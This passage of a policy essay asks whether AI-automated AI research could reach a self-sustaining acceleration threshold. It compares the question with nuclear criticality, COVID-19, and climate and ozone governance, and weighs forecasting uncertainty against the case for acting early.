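The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues allows a rough comparison with criticality margins. They estimate that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has raised research productivity by about 9%, and that self-sustaining acceleration requires about 15%. If the strength of the feedback loop is proportional to this gain, it is at 60% of its threshold (9/15). Cunningham and colleagues do not calculate this ratio, and weaknesses in either estimate also affect it.

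At face value, 0.6 is far below the threshold, since criticality analysts may permit a k of 0.935. The formula for subcritical multiplication also applies to the AI feedback loop. A pile with a k of 0.6 turns each stray neutron into 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, neutrons in total. In Cunningham and colleagues' equations, a loop at 0.6 eventually makes algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast as they would without the feedback, if outside inputs keep growing steadily. Research could therefore double in speed while the loop was still far below its threshold.

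The possible error is larger than the margin. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, as one published estimate suggests, the same 9% puts the loop at about 1.2. If human labour makes up only half of research effort and that effort grows sixfold a year, the loop is at about 0.2. In the worked example of a criticality limit, bias and uncertainty together came to 0.015, and analysts derive such figures from assemblies that were actually critical. No AI research loop is known to be at its threshold, so nobody can test the formula on one.

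*TasteVal*, a benchmark published in October 2026, shows how easily the estimate can change. It measures how well AI models design experiments and learn from the results, which is part of what researchers call taste. Each of 20 models worked on up to eight small AI research problems, with a second AI writing the code. For comparison, 24 human researchers worked under the same limits on computing power. The best model matched the researchers with less than half the computing power.

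Cunningham and colleagues count only the research gains from making AI researchers more productive. *TasteVal* adds the gains from better-designed experiments, which get more out of the same chips. It estimates this second effect at about 15% per ECI point, assuming that results on small problems carry over to the largest laboratories. For the first effect, Cunningham and colleagues' sources imply that one ECI point has the same effect as adding 15 to 30% more AI researchers. If the figure is 22%, the two effects average about 18.5% in a fully automated laboratory that spends half its budget on experiments and half on running AI researchers. That puts the loop at 1.2 times its threshold.

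The result depends on full automation. If a third of the budget still goes to people, the loop passes its threshold only in the upper half of the 15 to 30% range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. Experiments probably take more than that now, since one estimate attributes 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 to them. By this calculation, today's laboratories are below the threshold, but one could cross it by automating the work of its remaining staff, without improving its models.

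### Training runs as delayed neutrons

Fermi could control his pile by hand because it needed delayed neutrons to keep growing. *Delayed Neutrons* (Pesce, 2026) argues that slow steps in AI development have the same effect. Training a new generation of models takes months, building a chip plant takes three to four years, and power supply takes longer still. Companies also require people to approve certain changes. These delays keep AI progress slow enough for institutions to respond, but Pesce warns that they are shrinking. Systems that learn while in use do not have to wait for the next training run, and a company that drops human approvals can move faster than its rivals.

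The comparison works only as long as the loop cannot grow without its slow steps. Suppose that each advance leads to 1.1 further advances, some within a week through better software around the model and the rest after half a year through a new training run. The shares in this table are invented:

| Further advances within a week | Further advances after half a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
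| 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.6 years |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 8 months |
| 1.05 | 0.05 | 2.7 months |

All three loops are equally far above the threshold. In the first two, the fast advances would die out without the training runs, so the length of those runs determines how quickly the loop grows. In the third, which corresponds to prompt criticality, the fast advances sustain growth on their own, and longer training runs would hardly slow it.

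Physics fixes the share of delayed neutrons, so engineers know exactly where prompt criticality begins. For AI, the split between fast and slow improvements is unknown, and companies can change it. METR's experiment, in which AI agents soon ran out of easy improvements, is mildly reassuring, though it covered only one task.

Reactors also have a protection that does not depend on operators, because rising heat lowers k in a well-designed core. Hardening has a similar effect in Burtsev's model, where it eventually ends every acceleration. But in his fastest scenario, R_AI falls below 1 only after AI has become superintelligent, which is too late to be a safeguard.

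Pesce wants insurers to enforce the remaining delays because they can change prices much faster than parliaments can change laws. That could work for ordinary AI failures, which produce claims that insurers can learn from. A runaway acceleration has no claims history, so an insurer would have to rely on the same untested models as everyone else.

### What COVID-19 suggested about institutions

Comparisons with COVID-19 mostly concern how people respond to growth. Victoria Krakovna's *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020) uses Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than current growth, since world output now takes more than 20 years to double.

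In principle, a slow takeoff gives institutions time to learn from weaker AI systems, respond to warning signs and agree that there is a problem. Krakovna argues that the pandemic offered the same opportunities and most governments missed them. They had learned from SARS, but the new virus also spread from people without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning from China and mostly failed to stock up on protective equipment. Many people still dismissed the virus as "just like the flu" in March 2020, so anyone who wanted to act in time had to do so before a consensus formed and risk seeming to overreact.

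Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, thought the COVID-19 pandemic was more like a fast takeoff than a slow one, because the virus had been irrelevant until early 2020. He also expected the effects of AI to be as obvious as those of cars, because under a slow takeoff AI would be doing much of the economy's work well before the most dramatic changes. Establishing that COVID-19 was worse than seasonal flu, by contrast, had taken months of careful data analysis.

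Krakovna replied that the virus had not arrived in a world without pandemics, since experts had warned of one for years. She agreed that people would notice AI's economic effects, but doubted they would conclude that far more powerful systems were coming. If every home had a robot, she said, some people would take the absence of robot uprisings as proof that the worries were overblown. She also said she was not very confident in the analogy overall.

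Events since then support both of them on different points. AI is now hard to miss, as Barnett expected, but the public cannot see how fast AI research is moving. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* says it is entirely possible that automated research will speed up AI dramatically without most of the public and policymakers really noticing at first. METR's assessment of Anthropic is an early example, since the steeper trend is much clearer in the scores of unreleased models.

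Another reader pointed out that most institutions had acted within about two months, which was too slow for the virus but would be fast enough for a takeoff lasting years. In Chan and colleagues' central case, progress becomes ten times as fast in about 17 months, so a response within two months would be soon enough if somebody recognised the start. Practice may also speed up responses. Krakovna later noted that Britain had again delayed a lockdown when the Alpha variant spread, but thought that governments had generally responded faster to Omicron than to the original virus.

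### How an epidemic differs from AI research

The philosopher William MacAskill has used early COVID-19 case counts to argue that a small but fast-growing number deserves attention before it becomes large. This reasoning was sound in February 2020 because people knew what they were counting and what would happen if the count kept doubling. The argument is weaker for AI in several ways.

British modellers could use estimates of R from Wuhan without waiting for British data, because the virus behaved in much the same way in Italy and Britain. AI research has no comparable earlier case to draw on. Developments at the leading company could warn the rest of the world, as the outbreak in Wuhan did, but only if the company publishes what it sees, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The warning might also come only shortly before other companies reach the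 same point, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, another essay that draws on the pandemic, describes COVID-19 as "essentially pure threat", whereas AI also brings benefits. Acting on a false alarm would therefore do more harm with AI, because a halt would take away something people want. Growth in an epidemic frightened people into staying at home, which lowered R, but improvements in AI lead customers and investors to pay for more chips and researchers, which tends to speed up the growth. There is also resistance to AI, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a figure of $85 billion for the American data centre projects cancelled over three years.

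A nuclear pile with a k of 0.6 is useless as a source of power, so its builders have to approach the threshold to get useful power from it. AI is already useful below its threshold, so companies don't need to cross it to make money, but the money they make pays for research that may bring them closer.

The choice of quantity causes another problem. An infection is a natural unit, and epidemiologists argue about how many cases they have missed but not about whether to count cases. In AI the choice of measure can decide whether there is an acceleration at all, as three results from *TasteVal* illustrate:

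| What *TasteVal* measures | Trend |
|---|---|
| Computing power that human experts would need to match the model's result, relative to what the model used | Doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months since |
| Quality of the final result, relative to the experts' | Doubled every 15 months, with no significant break |
| Error when predicting the results of experiments | Falls by a roughly constant amount each year |

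The first two measures come from the same runs of the same models. Near the limit of what a task allows, a slightly better result can require far more computing power, so steady gains in quality can appear as a sudden acceleration in the first measure. Both are valid, but the first is better for estimating how much AI saves on chips, and the second for judging how good its work is. One person could therefore cite this benchmark to argue that AI research skill is exploding, and another to argue that it is improving steadily.

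### Climate and ozone

Climate policy and AI policy create similar incentives: both require sacrifices now to prevent harm later, and each country would prefer that others make them. Competition may be even harder to restrain in AI. A country that keeps burning coal saves money, but its advantage does not grow on its own. If AI research is above its threshold, small leads do grow, so a laboratory that continues while others wait could pull further ahead.

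The track records of climate and AI projections are much less alike. Most of the climate projections that Hausfather and colleagues evaluated proved accurate, whereas the speed-up that the AI Futures Project now sees at Anthropic was very unlikely under the group's own model. One miss does not discredit AI forecasting, but the field has no record of successes to offset it.

Nobody can currently repeat the climate scientists' scoring for AI. It requires a record of the actual inputs, which for climate are mainly emissions and for AI would be training compute and research effort. AI companies publish too little about either.

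Climate models also rest on physics that scientists can test in a laboratory, such as how CO₂ absorbs heat. Their main uncertainty is how much warming to expect. The top of Charney's range of 1.5 to 4.5°C is three times the bottom, but every value in it means warming. Models of AI research differ even on the kind of outcome. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates a case in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Halperin, estimate that the present feedback loop is too weak to sustain any acceleration. The results are compatible, because the first assumes full automation of software research and the second describes today's laboratories, but the outcome depends heavily on a level of automation that nobody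 has observed.

Time is the other large difference. The parties to the Montreal Protocol could wait three years before tightening its weak first limits. In Chan and colleagues' central case, less than three years pass between the start of the acceleration and the point where their model breaks down.

AI is closer to ozone than to climate in that a few companies build the most capable AI, just as a few companies made nearly all CFCs, so governments know whom to regulate. But DuPont expected to sell substitutes for CFCs, while nobody has offered AI companies a comparable product to switch to.

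### Unreliable probabilities and the evidence dilemma

A dispute about what governments should do with weak evidence underlies these comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters can base a probability on how often something happened in the past or on a well-tested theory, and they have both for asteroid impacts. They have neither for extinction by AI, so they must rely on personal judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the probability of extinction by AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on other questions, put it at 0.38%. The two groups still disagreed after months of discussion. A good record on ordinary questions is also little evidence that someone can tell a 3% risk from a 0.3% one.

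Their argument is strongest when it addresses power as well as accuracy. If governments accept such numbers, whoever supplies them can justify almost any restriction, including ones that concentrate AI in a few companies and make society more fragile. The 1976 swine flu programme shows that acting on expert judgement can do harm.

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and some 30 governments support, describes the opposite danger as part of an "evidence dilemma". Measures that governments take early, on limited evidence, may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, and it may even be too late to reduce the risk. The best argument for acting early is that waiting is also a decision, and that conclusive evidence of a runaway acceleration might not arrive until the acceleration is happening. If progress comes in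 a few large jumps, Li and colleagues' ideal observer cannot be sure until the pace has risen at least tenfold.

If progress comes in many small steps instead, the same observer can be sure with most of the time still left. The evidence dilemma is therefore severe for some kinds of acceleration and mild for others, and nobody knows which kind to expect.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest for forecasts of extinction and weaker for forecasts of research speed. In a METR study of August 2025, superforecasters gave an 8% chance, and experts a 20% chance, that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines chips with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Anyone will be able to check those forecasts within a few years if companies release the data. A rule such as Amodei's waiting period is also meant to limit research speed, so people can debate it sensibly without a probability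 of extinction.

Better measurements will not necessarily make the estimates stable. When *TasteVal* replaced a judgement-based figure in the AI Futures Project's model with its own measurement, the share of simulations in which better taste alone produced ever faster acceleration rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor could take this as proof that the model's output is too fragile to use. Their opponents could reply that measurement has begun to replace guesswork and that the result makes the case for acting more urgent. Both would be right, because the new figure is better than a guess but applies to small problems with clear scores. None of the 540 submissions that *TasteVal* classified contained a truly new component, although the human researchers' submissions did not either.

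More evidence may also not settle the question if people haven't agreed on how to interpret it. *When AI Builds AI*, published by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, reports that some observers see the use of AI in AI research as the early stage of a feedback loop, while others see it as something more mundane. Each side could say in advance what result would change its mind, such as a gain per ECI point above or below 15% in a randomised trial.

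The two positions differ least over measures that are cheap and easy to reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that reduce uncertainty, and the evidence dilemma is itself a reason to collect evidence sooner. They conflict over costly measures that governments would have to take before the evidence arrives. The precedents offer only partial guidance there, because each differs from AI in at least one property that made early action easier to justify:

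| | Nuclear criticality | Ozone and climate | COVID-19 in early 2020 | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured threshold | Yes, and engineers can approach it from below | None for most damage; tipping points not located | R = 1, with R estimated within weeks | No; estimates fall on both sides |
| Tested model | Codes checked against critical experiments | Decades of scored warming projections; ozone models missed the hole | Spread well understood, behaviour assumed | Hardly tested |
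| Loop time | A hundred-millionth of a second to about a tenth of a second | No single loop; harm follows over decades | About a week | Seconds to years, depending on the loop |
| Reversibility | Easy before a burst, impossible after | Gases stay for decades or centuries | Spread can be reduced, deaths cannot be undone | A company can withdraw a model, but not stolen copies |
| Who controls the process | The plant's operators | A few CFC makers; billions of fuel users | Everyone who meets other people | A few companies and their chip suppliers |
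| Cost of a false alarm | Smaller batches, narrower vessels | Low for CFCs, high for fossil fuels | Lost schooling, income and freedom | Low for a short wait, high for a halt of years |
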